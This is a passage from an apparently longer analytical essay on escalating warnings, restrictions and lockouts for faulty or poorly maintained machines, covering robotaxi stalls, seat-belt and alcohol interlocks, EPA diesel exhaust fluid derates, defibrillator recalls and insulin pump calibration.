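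Some cars didn't move again without help, which caused more trouble than short stops would have. Waymo told KQED of 62 cases in which its staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car, and two in which emergency workers moved one. The SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

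Asking for confirmation at a confusing junction is a sensible rule for one car but dangerous when a thousand cars follow it at the same time, because each would block the road while it waited for an answer. Waymo said in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 were on duty and each request took a minute, 1,500 requests would take about 21 minutes to clear, and new ones would arrive in the meantime.

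Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of what it calls "an abundance of caution", and says it is now adapting them to its current scale. It has also updated its cars to recognise a regional power cut and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it means people will check the cars' judgement less often there. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in groups.

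A power outage can also cut off remote assistance. The outage disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger hundreds of stalled robotaxis could pose in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads.

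Similar problems have recurred. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

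Neglected cars could stop together in the same way, although none of these reports lists poor maintenance as a cause. Suppose a carmaker has sold 10,000 cars like the one in the example, and a dust storm hits a city where many owners have let their lens washers run dry. Cars at home can refuse to start without blocking anybody, although their owners may be stranded. Cars on the road should use their remaining ability to reach a side street or car park. The carmaker should also test what happens if a large share of its cars stop within the same hour, because the safest response for a single car can be the wrong one when many cars do it at once.

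### Making sure there is somewhere to stop

A car needs working sensors to stop well. Brettin and colleagues argue that stopping without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end safely. In their example, a car reaches roadworks it can't handle and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the car may not be able to stop properly because it is outside its operating domain. They propose that a car with remote help should operate only where it can stop adequately without the connection.

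Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that perhaps no automated car should drive in an area where an emergency stop would leave it in unacceptable danger, even if it can drive there. UN Regulation 157 also links speed to stopping, permitting a system to drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place.

For the example car, this is a reason to avoid long tunnels and bridges without a hard shoulder, even at low speed, and to have a separate stopping system with its own sensor and computer. Without one, the dirty camera that caused the stop might also have to guide the car to the kerb.

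### Deciding when the car may drive normally again

After a UN Regulation 157 system stops a car in an emergency, it switches off, and the car stays stopped until the driver moves it. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, and the usual conditions then apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed in 2024 to clarify when such a system may switch itself back on at a new engine start. Kröger and Brettin cite the standard ISO 23793-1, under which a person must always be involved before a stopped automated vehicle resumes its trip.

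A person helps only if he has better evidence than the car's sensors provide. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator relies mainly on data from the stranded vehicle. An operator who looks through the example car's dirty camera may miss the same cyclist that the software missed. A passenger can get out and look at the lens, but she can't see whether the camera is misaligned by one degree.

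Moving the car before it is fixed carries other risks. The connection could fail partway, the car could swerve into a worse position, or drivers who expect it to stay still could misjudge what it is doing. Those risks may be worth taking to get the car out of a motorway lane, but not to finish the trip.

The evidence for lifting a restriction should match the fault that caused it:

| Problem | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
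|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | The washer has run | The camera passes a repeat test and detects a known object at the required distance |
| Misaligned or uncalibrated camera | The service record shows a workshop visit | The workshop measures the angle within tolerance, and a short, slow drive confirms it |
| Computer errors | The computer restarts normally | The workshop replaces the faulty part, or the computer runs without errors for long enough |

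The limit for lifting a restriction should also be stricter than the limit for imposing it. If the car uses 60% of normal picture contrast for both, a lens at 61% could pass in the driveway and fail at the first junction. Requiring 70% to resume driving would prevent most of these reversals.

The rarer the errors were, the longer the error-free run has to be. If they came at random at a rate of *λ* per hour and nothing has changed, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), which falls below 5% after about 3/*λ* hours. If the example car's computer produced an error every ten hours, 30 hours without one would be reasonable evidence that the problem has gone. But the median defective processor in Google's data centres gave a wrong answer only once in about 1,200 hours of testing. Getting the same evidence for a fault that rare would take 3,600 hours, or nearly ten years in a car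 that drives for an hour a day, so it makes more sense to replace the computer.

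## Moving from warnings to restrictions and lockouts

The owner has to take the example car to a workshop to have its camera realigned, and he has already ignored two notices. The manufacturer could have the car send a third notice, limit what it will do until he books an appointment, or refuse to start. Carmakers and regulators have tried all three on ordinary cars and trucks, with mixed results.

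### What a warning can achieve

Some of the best evidence on maintenance warnings comes from tyres. Since 2007, US rules have required new cars to light a dashboard symbol when any tyre is at least 25% below its recommended pressure. NHTSA measured the tyres of about 6,000 vehicles in 2010 and 2011 and compared vehicles from model years 2004 to 2007, when only some had the warning. Those with it were about 56% less likely to have a severely underinflated tyre.

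That is a large effect for a warning light, but this was not a randomised experiment, and the first cars to get the sensors may have had more careful owners. The light also left more than two-fifths of the problem unsolved, even though air costs little or nothing and most filling stations have it. A warning about a job that needs a workshop appointment will probably do worse.

Fastening a seat belt is even easier. In the early 2000s, Allan Williams and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, observed drivers bringing Fords to dealerships. Some of the cars had a reminder that chimed on and off for about five minutes if the driver stayed unbelted. In those cars, 76% of drivers wore belts, compared with 71% in Fords without the reminder. The reminder therefore led about one in six of the drivers who would otherwise have gone unbelted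 to buckle up.

Longer sounds work better. The institute later lent cars to 49 drivers who admitted that they didn't always buckle up and had recently been fined for it. A 90-second chime raised their belt use by about a third compared with an intermittent one. Limiting the car to 15 mph until the driver buckled up had a similar effect. The groups were small and each driver had each car for only a week, but a persistent noise seems to work about as well as a restriction when the task is free and takes two seconds. The finding also counts against Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" message.

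### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Under a US federal rule, most 1974-model cars had a seat-belt lockout that kept them from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Roadside observers found about 59% of drivers in these cars wearing belts, compared with about 28% in 1973 models, which had only a warning buzzer and light.

Drivers hated the interlock, which could stop the car from starting if a bag of groceries or a dog was on the passenger seat. The 59% also means that about four drivers in ten had found a way around it, for example by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind them. In October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or any buzzer lasting longer than eight seconds. Congress lifted the buzzer limit in 2012, but NHTSA still may not require a seat-belt interlock.

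The seat belt interlock roughly doubled belt use and lasted about a year. It lost public support because of its false alarms and severity, and the ban that followed also weakened the buzzer, a milder measure, for nearly four decades. A carmaker that locks out too many owners for bad reasons risks a similar backlash against refusals that protect people.

### Alcohol interlocks that need servicing

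Courts and licensing authorities order many drunk drivers to fit an alcohol interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample. The interlock is also one of the few everyday machines that refuse to operate when their own maintenance has been missed.

The breath sensor drifts with age and use, so a technician has to test it against a gas with a known alcohol content. American states typically require this every month or two. If the driver misses the appointment, the device counts down a grace period of several days and then prevents the car from starting, even if the driver is sober. A technician can end the lockout by servicing the device, and providers can often issue a code that allows one trip to the workshop.

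A calendar limit makes sense here because neither the driver nor the device can reliably tell whether the sensor has drifted. At the appointment, the technician also downloads the record of failed tests and looks for tampering, so the lockout keeps a driver from avoiding supervision by skipping it. The lockout applies only at the start of a trip. If a driver fails a repeat test on the road, the device may sound the horn, but it doesn't cut the engine.

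Reviews of the research have found that drivers with an interlock are re-arrested for drunk driving about two-thirds less often, and that the benefit largely disappears once the device is removed. These figures measure the effect of the breath test as a whole, so they don't show how many drivers keep their service appointments because of the lockout. Unlike a family that has bought a driverless car, these drivers have already endangered others and often accept the interlock to avoid losing their licence.

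### Why diesel trucks slow down when a fluid runs out

The longest trial of restrictions to enforce maintenance involves diesel engines, which produce nitrogen oxides. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Since 2010, nearly all new American diesel trucks have used *selective catalytic reduction* to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. The system sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of 32.5% urea in water, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

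Operators have to keep refilling the tank, which costs money and doesn't make the truck drive any better. Manufacturers get approval for a control system that works only if operators do this. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), written by a group of former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff, describes this arrangement as unique in American vehicle pollution law.

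EPA therefore expected manufacturers to program a *derate*, a deliberate cut in the engine's power or the vehicle's top speed. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that EPA's early guidance suggested warnings that intensified as the tank emptied. If the driver ignored them, the truck was to slow to 5 mph as quickly as it safely could. In practice, a truck could drop to that speed within four hours of the system detecting a problem, according to EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Guidance* (2025).

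EPA's 2023 rule replaced this with a much slower schedule for engines from model year 2027 onward. Manufacturers had no gentler schedule for older engines until August 2025, when EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Nonroad Compression-Ignition* (2025) gave them one they could install as a software update. The table compares the three schedules for a long-distance truck, with hours and miles counted from when the engine detects or confirms a fault.

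| Stage | Earlier guidance | 2023 rule, for 2027 engines | August 2025 guidance, for earlier engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | Within hours | 65 mph at once | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours |
| Further steps | None to speak of | 60 mph after 6 hours, 55 after 12, 50 after 20, 45 after 86, 40 after 119, 35 after 144 | 30% less torque after 4,200 miles or 80 hours |
| Final limit | 5 mph after about 4 hours | 25 mph after 164 hours | 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |

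A truck with 15% less torque, the engine's turning force, climbs hills more slowly but can still keep up on a level road. At eight hours a day, 160 hours is four working weeks.

Many accounts say that trucks slow to 25 mph at 10,500 miles. Lockridge (2025), in *EPA Acts to Curb Sudden DEF-Related Diesel Engine Derates*, attributes that figure to EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin. In the guidance letter, 10,500 miles is the point at which motor coaches slow to 50 mph. The announcement by EPA (2025) also lists 100 hours for a truck's first step, while the letter lists 10 hours. Drivers can hardly be expected to plan around a schedule that the agency states inconsistently.

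The guidance is voluntary, so a truck keeps its old derate until its manufacturer writes an update and somebody installs it. By July 2026, manufacturers had made new software available for more than a million engines, according to EPA.

### Sensors that reported bad fluid

A driver can fill the tank with water, which costs less than the proper fluid and is harder to detect than an empty tank. So most manufacturers added a *urea quality sensor*, which measures the concentration of the fluid.

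These sensors fail often. Lockridge (2026) reports in *EPA Targets DEF Sensor Failures Behind Truck Derates* that the Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association ranks them among the least reliable parts of the selective catalytic reduction system. According to EPA, a sensor error in 2021 led to failures across all brands and an industry-wide recall. Some drivers who had filled the tank with good fluid were still limited to 5 mph. Parts shortages also meant that an owner who wanted to replace a sensor immediately might not be able to get one.

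On 27 March 2026, EPA told manufacturers that they could drop the fluid quality sensor and rely on sensors that measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. If the fluid is too weak, the catalyst removes less nitrogen oxide and the exhaust readings rise. Exhaust sensors have the advantage of measuring the emissions that the rules exist to control, since a truck with clean exhaust isn't harming anybody, even if the reading in its tank is odd.

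Exhaust sensors also miss some cases of diluted fluid, though they detect many, and they usually take longer than sensors that measure the fluid directly, which is why all but one of the manufacturers had switched to direct measurement. EPA approves an exhaust-based system if the range of dilution it misses is too narrow to tempt a driver. This is a sensible test when drivers may be diluting the fluid on purpose, because a gap that would save a trucker a few dollars a year matters less than one that lets him use water instead.

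Nobody has published how often derates are false. In February 2026, EPA demanded failure data from the 14 largest manufacturers, which make more than 80% of these systems. EPA based the March guidance on a preliminary review of replies from 11 of them. The full data would show whether false derates are common, or rare but memorable, and the two call for different remedies.

### The proposal to replace derates with alerts

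EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, would end these derates for new engines in trucks and in farm and construction machines, and replace them with visible or audible notifications. Manufacturers would have to switch by model year 2029 and could do so earlier. EPA is also considering guidance that would let them make the same change to engines already in use.

Under the proposal, a driver whose fluid was running low would hear alerts that began several hours before the tank emptied and became more frequent afterwards. Each would last up to 90 seconds. Alerts about poor-quality fluid or tampering would come less often. A manufacturer could still derate an engine to protect it from catastrophic damage.

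EPA appears not to have issued a final rule yet. Clark (2026) reports in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that fleets were still waiting for one on 16 November 2026. The Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association wants EPA to finish by the end of the year so that its members can plan, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*. Unless it does, the 2023 schedule applies to new 2027 engines.

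### The case for ending derates

A derate can penalize an owner who has done everything right. *EPA Proposes Changes to Diesel Exhaust Fluid Requirements*, from the lubricant makers' trade association ILMA, reports EPA's acknowledgement that faulty sensors, wiring and diagnostics have triggered derates in vehicles with good fluid and no tampering. The owner then pays for a tow, a repair and a late delivery. A farmer whose tractor stops during harvest can lose part of a year's income to a fault unrelated to his maintenance.

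Slowing a truck to 5 mph on a highway also endangers its driver and anyone approaching from behind. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, calls the shutdowns a serious safety concern. An alert would let the driver finish the trip and make the repair somewhere safe.

Harsh derates may even increase pollution. A driver stranded twice by a bad sensor has a reason to pay someone to disable the whole emissions system. When EPA adopted the 2023 schedule, it expected gentler steps to make that less likely, as Lockridge reported in an earlier article.

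The financial estimates are harder to assess. The US Small Business Administration estimates annual savings of $727 million for family farms from the August 2025 guidance and $13.79 billion for the whole country from the March 2026 guidance. EPA repeats both figures without giving the calculation behind them. EPA expects the July proposal to save $12 billion, but mostly through shorter warranties, so that figure is little help in judging derates.

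Most of these complaints concern the old four-hour schedule. They are strong evidence against that schedule, but weaker evidence against the new one, under which a truck loses 15% of its torque after a day's driving and slows to 25 mph after four weeks. To justify ending derates altogether, EPA would need to show that drivers can't fix the problem in that time, or that false derates are still common under the new schedule. When EPA published its proposal, few trucks had run on the new schedules for long, and trucks under the 2023 rule were not yet on sale.

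### The case for keeping them

People who live beside highways breathe the exhaust of trucks whose owners save money by not buying the fluid. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, estimates that a truck running on water instead of the proper fluid can emit about 100 times as much nitrogen oxide as a compliant one. Suppose that a share *q* of an otherwise compliant fleet does this. Total emissions, compared with a fully compliant fleet, are then:

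(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 1 + 99*q*

If 1% of trucks run on water, the fleet's emissions almost double, so even a 99% compliance rate, which would satisfy most regulators, can be too low here.

The Board says that under the proposed rule, a driver could fill the tank with water and get away with it by clearing the fault code with a scan tool, disabling the alarm or putting up with the noise. Roadside inspectors in California have already found trucks with tape over the warning light. The Board also reports that tampering fell dramatically in California when derates were introduced. This is the most direct evidence that derates work, but the Board gives no figures, and other enforcement may have changed at the same time.

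The Board assumed that ending derates would raise the share of heavy trucks with disabled or waterlogged systems from 2% to 4.4%. On that assumption, California would have about 180,000 more tons of nitrogen oxides and 1,500 more premature deaths between 2027 and 2050. For farm and construction machines, the Board assumed a rate of 20%, which gives about 336,000 more tons and 2,300 more deaths.

NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), submitted jointly with the Environmental Defense Fund, the Sierra Club and other environmental groups, estimates that if 2% of trucks nationwide went without the fluid, emissions from 2027 to 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. That increase would cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths. If 20% of trucks went without it, the extra pollution would be about ten times as great.

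The weak point in all these estimates is the percentage, because nobody has measured how many drivers would ignore an alert. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) projects that the whole package will keep almost 90% of the pollution cuts expected from the 2023 rule, but that figure also rests on an assumption, that the number of drivers who use the fluid will not change.

The two positions can be compared by estimating how many drivers would have to stop using the fluid before it mattered. The coalition's 2% scenario works out at roughly 83,000 to 148,000 extra tons a year. EPA's own analysis, which doesn't count the effect of ending derates, projects that the rest of its proposal will add 31,000 to 40,000 tons in each of the years it reports. On these figures, ending derates would add as much as the rest of the proposal if between 0.4% and 1% of trucks went without the fluid. An opponent of derates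 would have to argue that alerts can keep the share below that, which is a lot to expect of them.

### Restricting only for confirmed conditions

The Energy Marketers of America, a federation of fuel sellers' associations, proposes a compromise. (News reports about "EMA" may mean this group or the Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association, which wants the new rule finished quickly.) Its members have invested in tanks and pumps for diesel exhaust fluid and would lose money if truckers stopped buying it. Its argument is good but should be judged with that interest in mind.

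Energy Marketers of America (2026) proposes that trucks respond to a broken sensor, a wiring fault or a doubtful reading only with an alert. A truck would lose performance only if its system reliably confirmed an empty tank, the wrong or badly diluted fluid, or tampering. Even then, the restriction would start late, stay modest, leave enough speed to reach a pump or a workshop, and end promptly after the repair. The federation opposes 5 mph limits and engines that won't restart, except where they prevent real damage.

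It also objects that EPA's proposed alerts are the wrong way round, because drivers who deliberately fill the tank with water or remove the catalyst would hear them less often than drivers who let the tank run empty. Drivers with an empty tank will usually refill it without much prompting, since the fluid is cheap and widely available.

Tampering is hard to confirm because the engine's computer cannot distinguish an unplugged sensor from one with a broken wire. EPA recognises that diagnostic systems have difficulty telling tampering from faulty parts. If a broken wire never leads to a restriction, any driver can avoid the restriction by unplugging a sensor.

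If the tank sensor stopped responding, an exhaust sensor would let the truck check whether its exhaust was still clean. If the exhaust sensor were also disconnected, the truck could give the owner much more time than for a confirmed fault, but not unlimited time. Similarly, EPA's 2025 guidance for farm and construction machines says that if a machine can't determine the quality of its fluid for eight consecutive operating hours, its software may treat the fluid as poor and start the countdown. The owner then still has 36 hours before the first loss of torque.

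The former EPA staff favour a simpler remedy. Because the law makes manufacturers responsible for emissions systems that work, EPA could require them to fix the sensors and wiring instead of excusing every driver from the consequences of an empty tank. That would address the cause of the false derates but do little for people who already own the trucks, some of which are out of warranty.

### How far the seat-belt studies apply

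EPA's main evidence that alerts will work is two recent studies of seat-belt reminders. EPA interprets them as showing that 90-second sounds get drivers to buckle up, which agrees with the Insurance Institute's findings. It is unclear whether people respond the same way to reminders about a different task.

| Task | What somebody has to do | Who is mainly at risk if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
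| Fasten a seat belt | Two seconds' work, free, without leaving the seat | The person who ignored the reminder |
| Inflate a tyre | A few minutes at a filling station | The driver, passengers and other road users |
| Refill diesel exhaust fluid | Stop, find a pump and pay | People who breathe the exhaust |
| Wipe a camera lens | A minute with a cloth | People in and around the car |
| Calibrate a camera | Book a workshop, pay and do without the car | People in and around the car |

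EPA acknowledges that wearing a seat belt is free and protects the wearer, whereas the fluid costs money and running out of it does the driver no physical harm. The Environmental Protection Network adds that buckling up is a decades-old habit backed by police and fines. Even so, about half of American drivers weren't wearing belts in 1990, when many states required them. The network calls EPA's plan "basically an honor system" and expects companies that buy the fluid to lose business to competitors that don't.

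EPA's position has some merit. Many truck drivers are employees, who have to listen to the noise in the cab but don't keep the money saved on fluid. Large companies also have more to fear from inspectors than single drivers do. But these points apply least to owners who drive their own trucks, because they pay for the fluid and can choose to live with the noise.

The tyre-pressure light might have been a better comparison, since it at least concerns maintenance, but it removed only slightly more than half of the problem it warns about. If alerts about the fluid worked as well, far more than 1% of the drivers who now refill only because of derates could stop refilling. The number of such drivers is unknown. The Energy Marketers of America cite EPA's concession that it can't currently determine how the proposed alerts would change behaviour compared with the 2023 rule. EPA also did not quantify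 the effect on pollution.

Manufacturers could settle much of this with a trial that uses alerts alone on a few thousand trucks and the gentle derates on a similar group, then compares how soon drivers refilled or made repairs. The exhaust sensors already collect most of the data needed. The Energy Marketers want EPA to wait until model year 2031 to allow the change, unless published evidence shows earlier that alerts work comparably well.

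A dirty camera lens is like an unfastened seat belt. The passenger can wipe it before leaving and is one of the people at risk, so a loud and persistent alert might be enough. Calibrating the camera is more like refilling the fluid, but slower and probably more expensive. A louder chime is unlikely to get it done, particularly when the person in the car is the owner's daughter rather than the owner. The California Air Resources Board makes a similar objection about farm and construction machines that run unattended, since nobody is there to hear the alarm. A driverless car should therefore send maintenance notices to the owner's phone as well as to whoever is on board.

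### Building an escalation schedule

An escalation schedule starts with a message and adds restrictions if nobody acts. The diesel dispute suggests what one needs.

The owner needs notice before anything changes, and the notice should state what is wrong, what will happen and when. "This car will stop using motorways on 14 May unless a workshop calibrates the front camera" is more useful than "Service required" because it gives the owner a reason to act and a deadline. The notice should also distinguish problems the owner can fix, such as a dirty lens, from those he can't, such as a computer fault.

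The time the owner then needs to make the repair depends on the availability of workshops and parts as well as on the risk. Four hours was plainly too little for a trucker with a failed sensor, and even two weeks would be too little if the part were out of stock for a month. The countdown should pause while the owner has a booked appointment or a part on order, though probably only once without further approval, as with an airline's extension of a repair deadline. Otherwise he could keep booking and cancelling.

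Giving owners more time to fix a problem exposes other people to harm. A truck that ran through all 164 hours of the 2023 schedule without any fluid would emit roughly as much nitrogen oxide as a compliant truck does in 16,400 hours, or about eight years of full-time driving. That may be tolerable if few drivers do it, because each extra hour adds only a little to the pollution that any one person breathes. A misaligned camera, however, could lead to a death on the first trip.

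Before it restricts anything, the system should confirm the fault with a second check that works in a different way. For example, a truck that reports bad fluid could check its exhaust reading. The system can still send messages while the fault is unconfirmed. If it can't confirm the fault because a sensor is missing or dead, it should impose the restriction anyway after a longer delay, or owners will learn to avoid restrictions by unplugging the sensor.

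Restrictions should tighten gradually, and each step should leave the vehicle safe to use and able to reach a repair shop. The 2025 guidance does this fairly well. A truck loses torque long before it is limited to low speeds, and even at 25 mph it can reach a shop, though it would still be a hazard on a fast road. EPA also exempts generators and farm pumps from the first loss of torque, because even a small cut in power can leave them unable to do their job. For a car, the steps could rule out the roads and speeds at which the suspected fault is most dangerous, which would reduce the risk as well as press the owner to get the repair.

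The restriction should end as soon as the evidence shows the problem is gone, without an extra visit to obtain a code. Slow clearing makes a repaired machine look broken and gives the owner reason to distrust the next notice. Someone could abuse prompt clearing by deleting the fault from the computer's memory every morning, so EPA's guidance for farm and construction machines restores the old countdown if the same confirmed fault returns within 36 hours. An honest owner whose repair failed doesn't get a new countdown either, but the machine goes straight to the final step only if it had already reached it.

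These elements could produce the following schedule for a car whose calibration is overdue but whose camera still passes all its measurements. The times are illustrative.

| When | What the car does | What would pause or end the step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the due date | Messages the owner with nearby appointments | A booking |
| Due date | Messages the owner again and tells whoever is in the car | Calibration |
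| 10 days overdue | Stops using motorways | Calibration, or one pause for a booked appointment |
| 30 days overdue | Also keeps below 58 km/h | Calibration, or a part on order |
| 90 days overdue | Drives only to a workshop | Calibration |

The lockout, as the last step, needs the most justification. It protects people if the manufacturer's data show that a hidden fault is likely enough after 90 days to make driving at 58 km/h unacceptable. Otherwise, the car should stay at the previous step.

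The car in the running example can't use this schedule, because its camera is already misaligned and its computer is producing errors. It should restrict itself or refuse to drive on the first day, depending on how dangerous the trip would be. A gradual schedule is for owners who are late with maintenance but whose machines still work properly. A manufacturer that applied it to a dangerous fault would let the owner use the car for 90 days when it could hit somebody.

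## Handling medical devices, where refusal can harm the patient

When a medical device refuses to operate, the patient may have nothing else to keep them alive, whereas a passenger whose car refuses to start is usually safe at home. Regulators therefore sometimes advise people to keep using a device with a known fault.

### How a defibrillator tests itself

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable machine for treating cardiac arrest, often kept on the wall of an office or station. In ventricular fibrillation, a common cause of cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the AED analyses the heart rhythm and gives a shock if one could help. An AED may sit unused for years, so it has to check itself for faults while idle.

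Philips' HeartStart AEDs run self-tests daily, weekly and monthly, according to the company's *Medical Device Recall/Notification* (2018), a letter to owners. If a test finds a problem, the AED chirps until somebody clears it. Single chirps can mean that the battery or pads have expired, and pressing a flashing blue button plays instructions. Triple chirps mean a potentially serious fault that could keep the AED from delivering a shock.

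An AED's chirp is a warning rather than a lockout, so anyone who opens the device in an emergency can still try to use it. The warning works only if somebody hears it and knows what it means. In a village hall that opens once a week, an AED could chirp for days before anyone noticed.

### Conflicting advice on the HeartStart recall

In 2012 Philips recalled HeartStart AEDs because a resistor could fail under high voltage and leave the device unable to deliver a shock. Safety+Health's *FDA issues reminder on Philips AED recall* adds that a faulty unit could wrongly indicate that it was ready. Healio's *FDA issues safety communication for HeartStart defibrillators* puts the number of units at about 700,000, while Philips counted 605,000 in 2013 and 660,000 in 2018.

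On 3 December 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised owners of the recalled automated external defibrillators (AEDs) to keep every unit in service until they had a replacement, even if a self-test had detected an error. The agency judged that using an AED that might fail on someone in cardiac arrest was better than not using one.

Ten days later, Germany's medical device regulator, BfArM, published its *Safety Notice for the HeartStart FRx or HeartStart HS1 automated external defibrillators* (2013). It told owners to remove a device from use and have Philips investigate it if it gave a triple chirp. The notice passed on a change that Philips had made to its manual in 2012 and was not a reply to the FDA.

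The two pieces of advice agree in most situations. Under both, an owner who has another working AED should swap it in. If someone has already collapsed, Philips' 2018 letter tells rescuers to follow the voice prompts even if the AED is chirping, and to remove and reinsert the battery, which can clear some errors. The German notice doesn't cover emergencies, so it doesn't contradict this.

The FDA and Philips give conflicting advice for when an AED gives a triple chirp, nobody needs it yet and the owner has no replacement. The FDA advises leaving it on the wall, while Philips' 2018 letter, like the German notice, says to take it out of service. A replacement can take a long time to arrive, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips and Laerdal brands of HeartStart HS1 Defibrillator* (2013) records that the recall of one HeartStart family stayed open until September 2020.

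Philips reports that in published studies about 25% of patients typically survive when a bystander uses an AED, and about 10% when nobody does. Suppose a chirping AED has a probability *w* of working, and that a failed attempt wastes enough time to cut survival from 10% to 8%. If no other AED is within reach, trying it is better when:

25*w* + 8(1 − *w*) > 10

This holds if *w* is above about 12%. The survival figures may overstate the benefit of AEDs, because people who collapse near one are more likely to have witnesses who start chest compressions quickly. But even if an AED raised survival only from 10% to 15%, the threshold would be about 29%.

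Suppose a working AED is two floors down, and fetching it gives the patient a 20% chance. The right-hand side becomes 20, and a lone rescuer should try the chirping AED first only if *w* is above about 71%. The FDA's advice is therefore better for an owner with a single AED, and the German advice is better for a building with several. Leaving a faulty unit on display is also risky, because a rescuer may run to it instead of to a working one. The owner of a single AED can reduce that risk by labeling it with the fault and the location of the nearest alternative.

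Reinserting the battery of a faulty AED can be right during a rescue, when it is unlikely to make things worse, but it is wrong in standby if the owner only wants to stop the warning sound. Philips warns that reinserting the battery may reset the AED so that it shows as ready when it can't deliver a shock, so the owner may erase the only sign of the fault.

### How often the self-tests miss a fault

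Philips states that fewer than 0.5% of these AEDs fail in a year and that the self-tests catch over 99% of critical problems. If both figures are right, 660,000 units would have up to 3,300 failures a year, and the self-tests would miss up to about 33 of them.

By March 2018, Philips knew of 13 cases in which the resistor had failed during treatment, out of more than 45,000 uses in which an AED delivered a shock, or about one in 3,500. In every case, the AED had given at least one shock before failing. Of the seven patients whose outcome Philips knew, five died, but most people in cardiac arrest die even when the AED works.

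Those figures are reassuring, but Philips had sounded more confident earlier. On 5 December 2013, it said that the self-tests would detect a resistor failure and that it had received no reports of patient harm (Philips, 2013). That month, the SCA Foundation (2013) reprinted an article in which Richard Lazar, of the company Readiness Systems, cited Philips' figure of 61 returned units out of 605,000. Returns are a poor measure of how often a part fails, because an owner who never hears the chirp won't return the unit.

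Lazar also calculated that AEDs of all makes fail in 0.19% to 0.49% of rescues, and he said a major cause was owners failing to inspect and maintain them. That is plausible, but he didn't say how many failures came from neglect and how many from defective parts.

### More recent recalls

Stryker, which makes HeartSine AEDs, now gives advice that combines the American and German positions. The company found that an internal part in some units could fail intermittently while the AED was charging or delivering a shock, and that the device would then stop working. HeartSine's *Field Safety Notices* (2026) recommends keeping an affected AED in service if the owner has no alternative, because tests indicated a low probability of failure. According to Stryker's *Updated HeartSine Field Action* (2026), some owners may not receive a replacement until 31 May 2027.

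Health Canada's *HeartSine® Samaritan® PAD SAM 350P/SAM 360P/SAM 500P* rates the recall for this fault as Type II, the middle of three grades. Recall Atlas' *HeartSine® Samaritan® PAD 350P/360P/500P* (2026), a copy of a Canadian notice dated 25 November, lists a recall of the same models as Type I, the most serious, and gives only "performance" as the reason. A higher probability of failure would be a strong reason to buy or borrow a second AED, but a weak reason to remove the only AED in a building.

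Stryker also shipped some HeartSine AEDs without a leaflet telling owners to switch the device off and on every three months. Without that check, nobody may notice that the voice prompts have failed. An owner who never received the leaflet hasn't neglected anything, but their AED may have the same fault as one whose owner ignored the instructions.

In April 2026, a recall covered 206 LIFEPAK defibrillators because of a similar gap in the evidence. Technicians had serviced them between July 2023 and November 2025, but there was no proof that anyone had done the required performance inspection. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LIFEPAK 15, LIFEPAK 1000, LIFEPAK 35, LIFEPAK 20e* (2026) records that the company asked owners to continue their daily checks while it arranged to correct the devices, but didn't ask them to stop using the defibrillators.

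Hospitals received comparable advice in September about the controllers for Impella heart pumps, which help a failing heart move blood. A review of service records had found controllers that lacked needed updates, and some might fail to start or become hard to control. *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Abiomed, recommended removing them, but that hospitals could keep using their stock while waiting for service. Abiomed had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the problem.

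### What an insulin pump does without reliable readings

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too much insulin can lower their blood glucose until they have a seizure or lose consciousness. If they go several hours with too little, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood.

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose. In 2016 the FDA approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. It was a "hybrid" because its Auto Mode controlled only background insulin, and users still had to enter their meals.

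The 670G's sensor also needed calibration. After the first day, the user had to prick a finger, measure their blood glucose and enter the result at least once every 12 hours, according to Medtronic's *Before using Auto Mode*. For many users, this maintenance was therefore due before breakfast and again before bed.

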